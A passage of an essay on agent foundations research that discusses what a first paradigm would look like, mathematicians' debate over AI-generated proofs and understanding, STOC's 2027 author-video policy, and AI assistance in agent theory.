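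Altair has also explained what success would look like. In his published conversation with Elizabeth about how a field gets its first paradigm, he expects someone to publish a framework that everyone reads and accepts, as happened with Turing and Shannon. Asked whether agent foundations was already reducing anyone's confusion, he answered, "Oh, no." He added that people can feel less confused even when their beliefs make no sense. General agreement is therefore not enough. Many authors, for example, thought the good regulator theorem had settled a question that it barely touched.

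Elizabeth's standard was stricter. She defined a paradigm as a single solution to problems that people had believed were unrelated. Plate tectonics explained mountains, magnetic stripes on the ocean floor, and a sharp boundary between the animals of Asia and Australia. People could use what they knew about one to make predictions about another. Agent theorists could meet this standard without waiting for powerful AI, for instance with a theory developed for robots that also made correct predictions about firms or bacteria.

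### When proofs become cheap

Until recently, proving a hard theorem usually required understanding the subject, so a proof was some evidence of insight. Now that AI systems can solve major open problems, a proof is weaker evidence. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Tao and 24 other Fields medallists declared that solving problems is only a proxy for understanding, and that mass-producing true statements could harm the growth of new ideas. Gowers, in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026), agreed with much of this but objected that many mathematicians, himself included, mainly want to solve problems and value understanding as a means to that end. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind, in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), argued that what counts as understanding has always changed. Mathematicians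 already accept some proofs too long for any one person to absorb. Sanderson, in *If math is more than proof, we need to better celebrate the rest of it* (2026), proposed giving academic credit for explanations that make a result seem natural, as mathematicians do for proofs.

STOC, a leading conference on the theory of computation, is testing a more direct remedy for its 2027 meeting. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* describes the worry that authors will submit AI-generated papers they can't explain. Each paper needs a 20-to-30-minute video in which an author presents the work, and STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow reviewers to reject a paper for a poor talk alone. Although no author may submit more than five papers, STOC still received 1,665, about twice as many as in each of the previous two years. The videos can show whether authors understand their proofs and why the problem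 interests other researchers. They are less likely to show whether a definition fits the idea it is named after, since an author can give an excellent talk about a theorem on the wrong concept.

Nobody seems to have applied the medallists' argument to agent theory. It should apply even more strongly there, because researchers in agent foundations want theorems mainly for the understanding they bring, so Gowers's defence of problem-solving helps them less. The closest discussion is a thread that began in March 2026, *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research*. A researcher who works with David Lorell reported that AI models were good at finding known facts and sometimes combined a few into a dense proof. For anything new they were "almost always useless", because their sentences sounded relevant but made no sense. When someone asked about newer models, the researcher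 was still testing them.

*Exploring Intrapersonal Game Theory* (2026) defines new kinds of equilibrium for games that people play against their own future or counterfactual selves, and its mathematics was developed "with substantial AI assistance". If AI makes it easy to define another equilibrium and prove theorems about it, a subject could reach von Neumann's baroque stage much faster than game theory did. But AI also makes checking easier. A theorist could ask a program to look for an unintended history like the one in which the gun unloads itself, or for a system that a theorem about agents excludes. The theorist can use the result only if people already agree on the right answer in that case, and agent theory has few such cases.
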